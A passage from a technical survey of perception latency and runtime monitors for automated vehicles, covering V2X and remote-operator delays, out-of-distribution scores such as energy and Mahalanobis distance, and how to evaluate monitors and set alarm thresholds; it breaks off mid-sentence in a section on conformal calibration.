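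Predictions that assume constant velocity also fail when someone changes direction. In Turkcan's simulation of a cyclist who swerved towards a pedestrian, the warning came only at the moment of closest approach, even without camera delay. Tests should include sudden stops and turns. They should also include pedestrians who first appear during the delay, because the system can't predict the position of someone it has not yet detected.

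In SWIFT, a large network analyses the scene once a second. Each analysis takes 0.94 s, so the results are between 1.0 and 1.9 s old when the car uses them. The developers trained the large network to predict the next 2 s, which covers this delay, and a small network adds the latest camera images to every decision. On NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes, the system scored 90.9 when the scene analysis was 1.5 s old, and 87.8 without the latest images. When the analysis was 2 s old, it scored 89.4 with the latest images and 83.8 without them.

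### Delay over a radio link

Cars can also exchange what their sensors detect, which could reveal a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, but the radio link adds delay. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) lists a minimum rate of ten messages a second for emergency vehicle warnings and two a second for slow vehicle warnings, both with a maximum latency of 100 ms. At two messages a second, the receiver's data can be 600 ms old just before the next message arrives, even if every message meets the latency limit. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h moves 5 m in that time. A requirement for such a system should therefore limit the age of the data as well as the latency.

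Delay varies on real links, though many studies assume it is fixed. *CooperScene* (2026) measured a direct radio link (C-V2X) between three vehicles and a roadside unit. Packet loss and latency fluctuated and made detection less accurate, even when the link had enough capacity for the data.

*Fresh, Not Full* (2026) builds on these measurements and reports that one frame of delay causes about half as much accuracy loss as eight frames. A tester who compared only zero and eight frames would miss how early the loss occurs. The paper proposes predicting the shared data, because confirming a correct prediction takes about one byte, compared with twelve for sending the data.

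A method that tolerates long delays can be less accurate at short ones. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) compares a new method with an older one called LRCP. When delays became irregular and reached 500 ms, the new method's average precision fell by 0.029 and LRCP's by 0.058. But LRCP was more accurate with little or no delay, and the two were about equal at 300 ms. A developer has to measure the delays on the actual link before choosing between the two methods.

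A driverless car may also ask a remote operator for help, for example with whether a gap in traffic is large enough. By the time the answer arrives, the gap may have closed. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAVQA*, tested this in CARLA with 100 trials for each setting. In one version, the operator judged the scene as it looked at the time of the question. In the other, the operator saw the predicted collision risk at the time when the answer would take effect. The collision rates in two of the three scenarios were:

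| Delay | Merging, current scene | Merging, predicted risk | Right turn, current scene | Right turn, predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 100% | 16% | 81% | 9% |
| 300 ms | 100% | 37% | 83% | 34% |
| 400 ms | 100% | 66% | 97% | 73% |

Prediction helped most at 200 ms and much less at 400 ms. The study doesn't report a collision rate without delay, so it can't show how many of these collisions the delay caused.

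A simple rule also stood in for the operator, stopping the manoeuvre when the estimated risk of a collision exceeded 30%. A real person would usually need more than 400 ms to look at the scene, understand the question and answer. Remote advice is therefore unsuitable for avoiding an imminent collision, which the car needs to do itself. In the system Xie and colleagues propose, the car checks each answer before acting on it and rejects outdated instructions, such as a route point it has already passed. A tester can check this by delaying an operator's "proceed" until another vehicle has entered the gap.

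## How detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

On the road, a car has no correct labels to check its detections against. A runtime monitor, which assesses during the drive whether perception is still trustworthy, therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. Most monitors reduce this evidence to a single score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### What a monitor can examine

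The simplest monitors measure properties of the raw image, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and can recognise a dark, foggy or blurred picture before the network processes it. They need no access to the network, which helps a carmaker that buys its perception software from a supplier. Schotschneider and colleagues find that such monitors work well on obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones. A sharp, well-lit picture of a kangaroo, for example, has normal brightness and contrast.

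Other monitors examine the network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. One method records the range of each neuron's output during training. If an output stayed between 0.2 and 3.1 on the training images, a value of 4.5 on the road raises an alarm. Features contain more information about the content of a scene than brightness does, but the monitor needs access to the network, and developers have to refit the monitor whenever they retrain the network.

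A monitor can also use the network's outputs, such as its confidence scores. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with different neurons switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary. The repeated runs add delay, since ten runs of 100 ms each take one second in sequence.

The last group of monitors checks whether results that should match do match. They can compare a camera with a lidar, or the edges in an image with those in the network's depth map and pixel labels. They can also compare successive frames to detect errors such as a pedestrian who vanishes in one frame and returns in the next. These checks fail when both results contain the same error, as when a camera and a lidar share a bent mount. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) points out that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth their cost in production vehicles.

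### Softmax probability and energy

A classifier gives each class a raw score called a logit, *z*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

The highest of these probabilities is the standard baseline score, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car. A real pedestrian produces the logits (8, 2, 0), and a scarecrow produces (3, −3, −5). For the pedestrian, the exponentials are 2,981, 7.4 and 1, so the top probability is 2,981/2,989, or 0.997. The scarecrow's logits are all five lower, but its top probability is also 0.997 because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

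The energy score does show it:

*E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

The pedestrian's energy is −log 2,989 = −8.0, and the scarecrow's is −log 20.1 = −3.0. Higher energy means weaker evidence for all the known classes, so a monitor with a threshold of −5 would flag only the scarecrow.

This works only if unfamiliar objects produce lower logits. Ordinary classifier training doesn't ensure that, because its error measure also depends only on the differences between logits. Developers can train a network to give high energy to unfamiliar examples, usually objects taken from other datasets. Li and colleagues warn that this retraining also shifts the boundaries between the known classes. They describe a method that avoids this by freezing the original network and training only a small added module.

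### Distance from the training data

Distance scores compare an input's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies and which features rise and fall together:

*D(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ))*

Here *f* is the list of features, *μ* is their average for a class, and *S* is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary. The monitor usually uses the values for the class the network predicted.

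As an example with two features, take a pedestrian's height in the image and how low the feet appear in it. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Nearby pedestrians look taller and their feet appear lower, so the two features have a correlation of 0.8. A tall figure with low feet lies at (2, 2), and a tall figure with feet near the horizon lies at (2, −2). Both are 2.8 from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

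*D(2, 2) = √((4 + 4 − 6.4)/0.36) = 2.1*

*D(2, −2) = √((4 + 4 + 6.4)/0.36) = 6.3*

The figure at (2, 2) is probably a nearby pedestrian, while the one at (2, −2) could be a picture on a billboard. Real networks have hundreds of features, which rarely have such a clear meaning.

The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single elliptical cloud. If the training data contain pedestrians by day and by night, their features may form two clouds with a gap between them. The class average then lies in the gap, so an input there has a small distance even though it resembles none of the training images.

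The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem:

*dₖ(f) = ‖f − f₍ₖ₎‖*

where *f₍ₖ₎* is the *k*th closest set of training features. An input in the gap is far from all its neighbours and gets a high score. The disadvantage is that the monitor has to store many training features and search them for every frame.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on familiar images and expect it to rebuild unfamiliar ones poorly. The score is the squared difference between the image *x* and the rebuilt version *x̂*:

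*r(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²*

Averaging the reconstruction error over a whole image can hide a small object. Suppose a piece of lost cargo covers 40 × 40 pixels in an image of 2048 × 1024. Even if the error there is 50 times the normal level, the average rises by less than 4%. A monitor for small objects therefore needs an error map rather than one average. An autoencoder may also learn to reconstruct unfamiliar objects well, which keeps the error low.

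Li and colleagues describe a variant called resynthesis, in which a second network generates a street scene from the perception network's pixel labels. The monitor then compares this scene with the camera image. If the perception network labels a sofa as road, the generated scene shows bare road where the camera image shows a sofa. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar objects, but a poorly generated scene can cause false alarms.

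### When an unknown object leaves nothing to score

Researchers developed most of these scores for image classification, where each image gets one label. An object detector may return fifty boxes or none. If it treats an unknown object as background, it returns no box for that object, so there is no score to check. Many detectors also score each class separately, so the softmax formula doesn't apply directly.

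When an image has several boxes, the monitor has to combine their scores. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever any box looks unfamiliar, and each familiar box has a 1% chance of looking unfamiliar. An image with 50 familiar boxes would then have a 39% chance of a false alarm, if the boxes are independent. Crowded streets would therefore cause the most false alarms.

When a network labels every pixel, each pixel's output can be scored even if the object is unknown, but pixels at the edges of familiar objects are often uncertain and cause false alarms. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to each pixel's output in three networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images mostly from German cities. Rejecting pixels with large distances greatly reduced labelling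 errors, even on datasets the networks had not been trained on, but left fewer pixels labelled. The paper gives an example requirement that at least half the pixels be labelled. A network could meet this by labelling the road and sky and rejecting every pedestrian, so a safety requirement would also have to specify which pixels matter.

Lidar adds the problem of sparse data, because a distant object may return only a few points whether it is familiar or not. Test data are also scarce, so researchers have inserted points from other recordings or from a simulator into real scans. The inserted objects can differ from real ones in signal strength and may lack the shadows and gaps of a real scan. A monitor can then score well by detecting signs of the insertion rather than recognising that the object is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues describe a fast lidar system that first groups the points into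 candidate objects and then uses energy to filter out unfamiliar ones. It can therefore score an object that a normal detector would ignore, if the grouping step finds it.

### Outside the design domain, unfamiliar or wrong

Dario and colleagues built three monitors for their network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Each one addresses a different question:

- **Is the aircraft outside its design domain?** The monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach cone.
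- **Is the input unfamiliar?** The monitor measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejects images with values that were extreme or absent in training.
- **Is the output likely to be wrong?** The monitor compares numbers from the network's last layer with the ranges it recorded for correct detections.

They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from the training data. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a false or badly placed box. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of all images:

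| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Likely error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but only by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would have been almost as effective. The network was wrong on 18% of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20% of images without any monitor.

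This is because the error rate, shown in the last column, was hardly higher on the images that the design-domain and unfamiliar-input monitors rejected than on images overall. These two monitors are therefore poor predictors of error on ordinary images, but predicting errors is not their only purpose. The developers have not shown that the system is safe when an aircraft is outside its approach cone, so an alarm there is justified even if the network happens to find the runway. Such an alarm still counts against the monitor in the table.

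The results changed when Dario and colleagues altered the images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong in 81.6% of images. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected all of these errors, but the likely-error monitor caught errors in only 4.7% of all images. The likely-error monitor depends on the network's own numbers, so noise that disrupts the network can also disrupt the monitor.

In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong in only 29.3% of images, but the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected almost 95%. Two thirds of all images were therefore rejected needlessly. With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the monitor missed most of the errors. The network was wrong in 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught errors in only 6.0% of all images, presumably because this blur barely changed the four image properties the monitor uses.

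### Monitoring image quality on farm machines

A tractor's camera often collects dust and mud. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that estimates whether an image is good enough for safe object detection. On 1,592 test images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or overexposed, it classified 97.6% to 98.9% correctly as safe or unsafe. An earlier version, described in *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2024), reached about 90% on its validation data.

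The newer result corresponds to about 18 to 38 wrong classifications. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of these were unsafe images that the monitor accepted, which is the more dangerous mistake. The test also covers only known types of image degradation, so it doesn't show how the monitor would respond to an unfamiliar object in a clear picture.

### Comparing whole scenes with a pretrained vision network

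In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) took features from large general-purpose vision networks instead of the car's own perception network. The general-purpose networks have learned from far more varied images than a driving dataset contains. The input monitor also needs no access to the perception network.

Their best results came from Grounding DINO, a vision network trained to find objects from text descriptions, combined with a normalising flow. The flow is an invertible network *g* that transforms the training features so that they follow a standard normal distribution, *N*. The estimated density of the original features is

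*p(f) = N(g(f)) · |det J|*

where the determinant corrects for how much *g* stretches or compresses the space around *f*. For a single feature with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, *g(f)* could simply be (*f* − 10)/2. A value of 16 then becomes 3, where the density is 90 times lower than at the average. The monitor treats a low density as a sign of an unfamiliar scene.

Keser and colleagues used Cityscapes as the familiar data. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

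| Method | Real obstacles on the road | Objects painted in by software | Heavy artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm, based on the network's gradients | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary pretrained network with flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO with flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

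Keser and colleagues suggest that energy did poorly because small anomalies barely affect the logits. But energy also did no better than chance in heavy fog, which changes the whole image, so this can't be the full explanation. GradNorm was excellent in fog and rain but slightly worse than chance on painted-in objects, so a good result on one kind of shift is little evidence of a good result on another.

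The obstacle result may be too favourable. The familiar images came from Cityscapes and the images with obstacles from another dataset, Lost and Found, so the monitor may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. The painted-in objects avoid this problem because the backgrounds are from Cityscapes, but the editing software may leave traces that the monitor could detect instead.

Milder and more natural changes were harder to recognise. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the best monitor also accepted 36% of images with light artificial fog and 35% of those taken in real rain. It accepted almost no images with artificial rain, which appears as drops on the lens.

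The researchers also tested whether unfamiliar scenes lead to more errors. They took pixel-labelling networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on street images from India. One network scored 45.9 mIoU on all the images and 50.5 on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The monitor's rating is therefore somewhat related to errors, but discarding three quarters of the images raised the score by only 4.6 points. A network of the same design scored 80.9 on Cityscapes in tests by Henriksson and colleagues, so even the most familiar Indian images remained difficult.

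Keser and colleagues report that, with the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, the monitor would have rejected practically all the Indian images. This helps to recognise that a car is in an unfamiliar country, but not to tell which scenes there the network can handle.

### Predicting missed people

A detector can also miss people in familiar images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to recognise these cases directly. They ran the YOLOv8 detector on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and labelled an image "unsafe" if the detector missed at least one person.

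The monitor combines the detector's internal features with those of DINO, another general-purpose vision network. It condenses the information from each into a list of 64 numbers, *a* and *b*, and compares their directions:

*s = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)*

Training pushes *s* towards 1 for safe images and towards lower values for unsafe ones. The monitor accepts an image only if *s* is above 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers usually give an *s* close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.125, so meaningless features would almost certainly cause an alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted the monitor to raise an alarm by default because it should not accept an image by accident.

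The monitor's threshold was set to reject about 5% of safe images. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the test images and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. On this familiar data, the monitor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.93. Nearest-neighbour distance and two other standard OOD scores reached only 0.53 to 0.54, so these measures of unfamiliarity were almost useless for predicting missed people.

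The new monitor had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from examples of missed people, while the standard scores used only safe images. An ordinary classifier that used both sets of features, but did not compare directions, still reached 83.7%. The main benefit therefore seems to come from the labelled failures and the combined features rather than from comparing directions.

The monitor doesn't find the people the detector missed, and the 84.5% excludes everyone in the rejected images. The monitor probably also rejects crowded scenes more often. If a detector has a 95% chance of finding each person, independently of the others, it misses at least one person in 5% of images with one person but in 40% of images with ten. In a busy city centre, where locating people matters most, the monitor might therefore raise alarms for most frames.

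The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar images. The share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in rain, snow and fog, and from an average of 29.1% to 34.2% across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons and tattoos. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts these results. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't measure the delay from running a second large network, which a carmaker would have to include in its latency budget.

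### Following the network's features over time

Yatbaz and colleagues monitor the lidar detector CenterPoint over several frames, because a pedestrian may disappear gradually behind a parked car. For each channel (one map of features) in two of the network's layers, their monitor calculates the average, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. This reduces each frame to 1,920 numbers. A small network then processes these numbers for the current frame and the three before it, which span 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the detector is missing an object.

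The test used 6,019 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed a road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car, or misplaced one there by more than 3 m. In total, 918 frames counted as errors.

Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. With a threshold that caught 95% of the errors, the share of error-free frames that caused an alarm fell from 81.8% to 75.9%. Both improvements are small. At this threshold, the monitor still can't be used as an alarm by itself, because only about 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for random alarms.

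The detector's own confidence was worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, so their highest confidence score is also higher. One clearly visible lorry can give a frame a high score even if the detector has missed the cyclist beside it.

The two layers that worked best come from the early and middle parts of the network. Adding a later layer lowered the AUROC to 0.692. The monitor combines the frames in 0.16 ms on an ordinary processor, not counting the time needed to extract and summarise the features.

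A version that used all three layers also predicted errors half a second ahead (AUROC 0.697) about as well as it detected current ones. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that some errors last for several frames, so the monitor may partly be detecting a miss that has already begun. To measure how much warning it gives, a tester would have to count only the moments when the detector first loses an object.

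## Evaluating a detector and setting its alarm threshold

A monitor's score affects the car only after a developer chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Most published measures either don't require a chosen threshold or set it at a conventional point, so the developer still has to work out what a result would mean on the road.

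### What counts as positive

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, because it compares the scores of random pairs of positive and negative examples. The other common measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), uses a single threshold. It is the share of negative examples the detector flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the positive ones.

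Papers differ on which class they treat as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats unfamiliar inputs as positive, so FPR95 is a false-alarm rate. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) treats familiar inputs as positive, so FPR95 is a missed-alarm rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

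Swapping the positive and negative classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the tester also reverses the score, but it can change FPR95 considerably. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 for unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is 0.96 either way, but FPR95 is 24% if unfamiliar images are the positive class and 12% if familiar images are.

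A third option is to count the network's errors as positives. Yatbaz and colleagues did this for their lidar monitor, so its false-alarm rate of 75.9% isn't comparable with an FPR95 for unfamiliar images.

### From a rate per frame to alarms per hour

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and raises false alarms on 1% of familiar ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.998, an excellent result by research standards. But at 10 frames a second, it would raise 360 false alarms in an hour of familiar driving (1% of 36,000 frames), or one every ten seconds on average.

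The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common unfamiliar frames are. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the formula:

*precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)*

Here *π* is the share of frames that are unfamiliar, *TPR* is the share of those that the monitor catches, and *FPR* is the false-alarm rate. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the car meets 3.6 such frames an hour, the monitor catches 3.4 of them, and only about 0.9% of its alarms are real.

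This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because they contain a much higher proportion of unfamiliar inputs than real driving does. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* used one unfamiliar input for every five familiar ones. With that mixture, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. On the road, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real.

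The result looks even worse when counted by encounters instead of frames. If each unfamiliar object stays in view for three seconds, it appears in 30 frames, so the car meets one about every eight hours. The monitor raises about 3,000 false alarms in that time.

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a similar calculation for fixed surveillance cameras. A nearest-neighbour monitor learned what was normal from one dataset and then looked for unusual events, such as a bicycle on a footpath. Its AUROC averaged 0.70 on the same dataset and 0.50 on others. With thresholds that caught 90% of the unusual frames, the median false-alarm rate was about 26,400 an hour on the same dataset and 32,500 on others. The rate on other datasets is 90% of all frames, so the monitor did no better there than random alarms. A driving monitor should transfer better, because its training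 data normally cover many streets, but this result is a good reason to test it in towns that those data don't include.

The lidar monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested shows how little a different threshold can help when the score is weak. The last column below follows from the formula and the 15% of test frames that contained an error:

| Errors caught | Error-free frames with an alarm | Alarms that are correct |
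|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |
| 99% | at least 92% | at most 16% |

Even a developer who accepted missing half the errors would get nearly three false alarms for every correct one.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

Warning only after three consecutive alarms reduces false warnings, but by much less than it would if false alarms were independent. Neighbouring frames are alike, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one usually causes another in the next. At 10 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame produces 360 false alarms an hour. If these were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. Suppose instead that each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 false alarms then form 72 runs, of which 64% last at least three frames, giving 46 false warnings an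 hour.

Like a tracker that waits for three detections, the rule also delays real warnings, here by at least 0.2 s.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, measured how many detections such a rule loses. They ran Apollo, the driving system from the earlier fault-injection tests, in the CARLA simulator. Their monitor reads the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software over ten frames and estimates whether the car will collide within three seconds. They compared it with SelfOracle, an older monitor that scores how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image. The table shows the share of collisions that each monitor predicted, with thresholds set for false alarms on 5% of safe frames:

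| Situation | Consecutive alarms required | New monitor | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles cutting in on a highway | 1 | 81.3% | 97.3% |
| Vehicles cutting in on a highway | 10 | 34.7% | 12.0% |
| Junction with crossing traffic | 10 | 72.1% | 44.2% |

On the highway, SelfOracle was better under a one-alarm rule and much worse under a ten-alarm rule. A developer therefore has to compare monitors under the rule the car will use. The developer also needs the number of safe drives with a false warning under each rule, to judge whether any reduction in false warnings justifies the lost detections.

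With a stricter false-alarm target of 1% and three consecutive alarms required, the new monitor predicted 82.6% of the junction collisions but only 33.3% of those on the highway. For the collisions it predicted, the average warning came 2.1 s ahead at the junction and 2.0 s ahead on the highway. Braking from 50 km/h to a stop at 6 m/s² takes 2.3 s, plus the response time. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their three-second horizon doesn't guarantee enough time to intervene.

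The simulated drives were also far more dangerous than normal traffic. At the junction, 8.7% of frames came within three seconds of a collision, and 56% of the alarms were correct at the 5% target. If only one frame in 10,000 were that dangerous, about 0.15% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

Cheng and colleagues then retrained the monitor on 50 more simulated drives, chosen by searching for situations in which it made mistakes. At the 5% target, the share of dangerous highway frames that it caught rose from 47.0% to 53.9%. On drives with collisions that the original monitor had missed, the share rose from 25.3% to 39.8%. Some improvement was likely on those drives because they were selected for the original monitor's failures, so a fairer comparison is with retraining on randomly chosen drives, which raised the share to 28.5%.

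### Why two detectors failed on Indian roads

A monitor can fail on a large shift because of how it combines its evidence. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) used Cityscapes, which shows mostly German streets, as familiar data and images of Indian roads as unfamiliar data. They tested two simple density methods on the features of U3HS, a pixel-labelling network. One fitted a mixture of bell curves to the training features, and the other measured the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. They also tested the average pixel uncertainty of U3HS and of a second network, Prior2Former, both of which can find unknown objects by marking pixels with high uncertainty.

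| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of bell curves | 0.79% | 0.998 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85% | 0.998 |
| U3HS, average uncertainty | 99.67% | 0.095 |
| Prior2Former, average uncertainty | 93.96% | 0.702 |

The paper doesn't state which class is positive, so the 0.79% could be either Indian images that the monitor accepted or false alarms on German images. The methods differ so much that this ambiguity hardly matters here.

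Schmidt and colleagues explain that the two networks search for small groups of uncertain pixels, such as an animal on the road. Averaging over the whole image discards the pattern of uncertainty, and the networks were not trained with unfamiliar images to be less certain across a whole scene. The density methods use features that describe the scene, and these differed clearly between the two countries. The first two methods used U3HS's own features, so that network contained the information needed to tell the countries apart, but its average uncertainty didn't reflect it.

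Averaging alone doesn't explain U3HS's AUROC of 0.095, because merely hiding the shift would have left it near 0.5. A value this low means that U3HS was usually more certain about the Indian images, possibly because they contained more plain road and sky and fewer object edges, where pixel labels tend to be uncertain.

The density methods may have succeeded partly by recognising the camera, because different cameras recorded the two datasets. When Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to the Cityscapes images, FPR95 rose above 60% for both methods. FPR95 fell as the fog thickened, from 84% at a visibility of about 600 m to 45% at 300 m and 7% at 150 m. Prior2Former's labelling score also fell, from 75.8 to 73.6 and then 68.5 mIoU. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that light fog is hard to recognise but does little harm. That is plausible, but it rests on three densities and an average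 score, which could hide a larger loss for distant pedestrians.

The detector was also unreliable when a white patch covered less than 0.7% of the image. In a 2048 × 1024 image, 0.7% is a square about 121 pixels on a side, large enough to hide a distant pedestrian. Schmidt and colleagues excluded these smaller patches from their analysis, so the good results they report apply only to larger ones.

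Density and distance scores are still a sensible first choice for changes that affect the whole image. They tend to be steadier across weather changes than scores based on reconstruction.

### Should a monitor look for errors or novelty?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should be judged by how many of the network's errors it catches, because its real purpose is to prevent errors. They also point out that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. In one of their examples, a network correctly classified 94% of the original images, then 80%, 55% and 38% as the images were brightened in steps. A tester would have to choose arbitrarily the step at which the images became unfamiliar, but could easily identify errors in labelled data.

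Their main experiment simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. On test sets with new kinds of object, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network made mistakes on familiar images too. The detector did worse on images with altered brightness, blur or deliberate attacks. The ranking of six real monitors changed when the researchers scored them on detecting the network's errors instead of novelty.

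These were small photographs with one label each, but the argument is stronger for driving, where unfamiliar scenes are rarer. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and always causes an error, while 1% of familiar frames also cause errors. About 101 of the 10,000 frames would then cause errors, and a perfect novelty detector would catch one of them.

The argument for flagging unfamiliar inputs, rather than just likely errors, is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. The developer has no measured error rate for such inputs, and a monitor that waits for signs of an error may react too late. Dario and colleagues found some support for this in tests on runway images. When they brightened the images slightly, the network was wrong in 28% of them. The unfamiliar-input monitor caught 85% of these errors, and the likely-error monitor caught 23%. But the unfamiliar-input monitor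 also rejected 80% of the images that the network got right, compared with 12% for the likely-error monitor. They consider many rejections acceptable because such conditions are rare. This is less convincing for cars that often have to drive in conditions such as fog.

Their test used separate images, so it can't show that the novelty alarm comes earlier. The fog results from Schmidt and colleagues suggest it may not, because the monitor recognised fog reliably only at the density where the labelling score had already dropped several points.

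In conditions that the developer has tested, perception errors are a better target for a detector than novelty. A novelty monitor is useful for recognising when the car has left those conditions. A test report should list the alarms it raises outside them separately instead of counting them as ordinary false alarms.

### A procedure for setting the threshold

The developer first decides how many false alarms the vehicle can tolerate, for example one in ten hours if each alarm makes it brake. The threshold should then catch as many dangerous errors as possible within that limit. Standard formulas can lead to a bad choice. A common one takes the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct results accepted. It gives a higher score to a monitor that catches 99% of errors and accepts 96% of correct results than to one that catches 95% and accepts 99%, although the first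 raises 1,440 false alarms an hour and the second 360.

Building the monitor, setting its threshold and testing it each require a separate set of drives. Splitting individual frames at random would put nearly identical pictures in all three sets. Dario and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images of a runway in the same set. For a car, all frames from a drive should stay in the same set, as should repeated drives along the same road. Successive alarms with the same cause should count as one event, and the report should give events per hour.

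Examples of the expected problem help to set the threshold, but the test then provides little evidence of how the detector will handle other problems. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 monitors on nine kinds of unfamiliar or altered image. Thresholds worked best when the data used to set them included the same kind of image as the test. When that kind was unavailable, using familiar data alone worked better than adding the other eight kinds. Studies that tune and test a monitor on two halves of the same foggy dataset therefore tend to overstate how well it will handle an unexpected problem. At least one kind of degradation should appear only in the final test.

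Evaluators should also weight each error by how dangerous it is. Suppose a network makes 100 errors, of which 90 concern parked cars in other lanes and ten concern people in the car's path. Monitor A catches 88 of the errors about parked cars and two of those about people, while monitor B catches 50 and nine. A catches 90% of all errors and B only 59%, but B is safer. One possible weight is the deceleration the car would need to avoid the missed object. Because any weighting involves judgement, evaluators should report the unweighted counts too.

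The report should also give results for each condition, because an overall rate can hide a weakness, as SMIRK's did with partly hidden pedestrians. A single score can't show what kind of problem caused an alarm. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that standard scores separated familiar images well from several kinds of unfamiliar ones, but the scores for those kinds overlapped heavily. They also proved that quite different shifts can produce the same distribution of scores. A car might need to clean its lens in one case and slow down in another, so the tester should check whether the monitor provides enough information to choose the right response.

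The last measurement is detection delay, the time from the start of a problem to the alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that learn by trial and error, shows that the best monitor can depend on whether monitors are compared by AUROC, false-alarm rate or detection delay. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for AI-controlled robots, every monitor raised its alarm too late for recovery in more than half of the failures for which the researchers could compare the alarm time with the deadline for recovery.

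### Conformal calibration and its limits

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee on false alarms. The developer collects *n* scores from situations in which perception worked, sorts them from lowest to highest and chooses a false-alarm limit *α*. The threshold is the score at position

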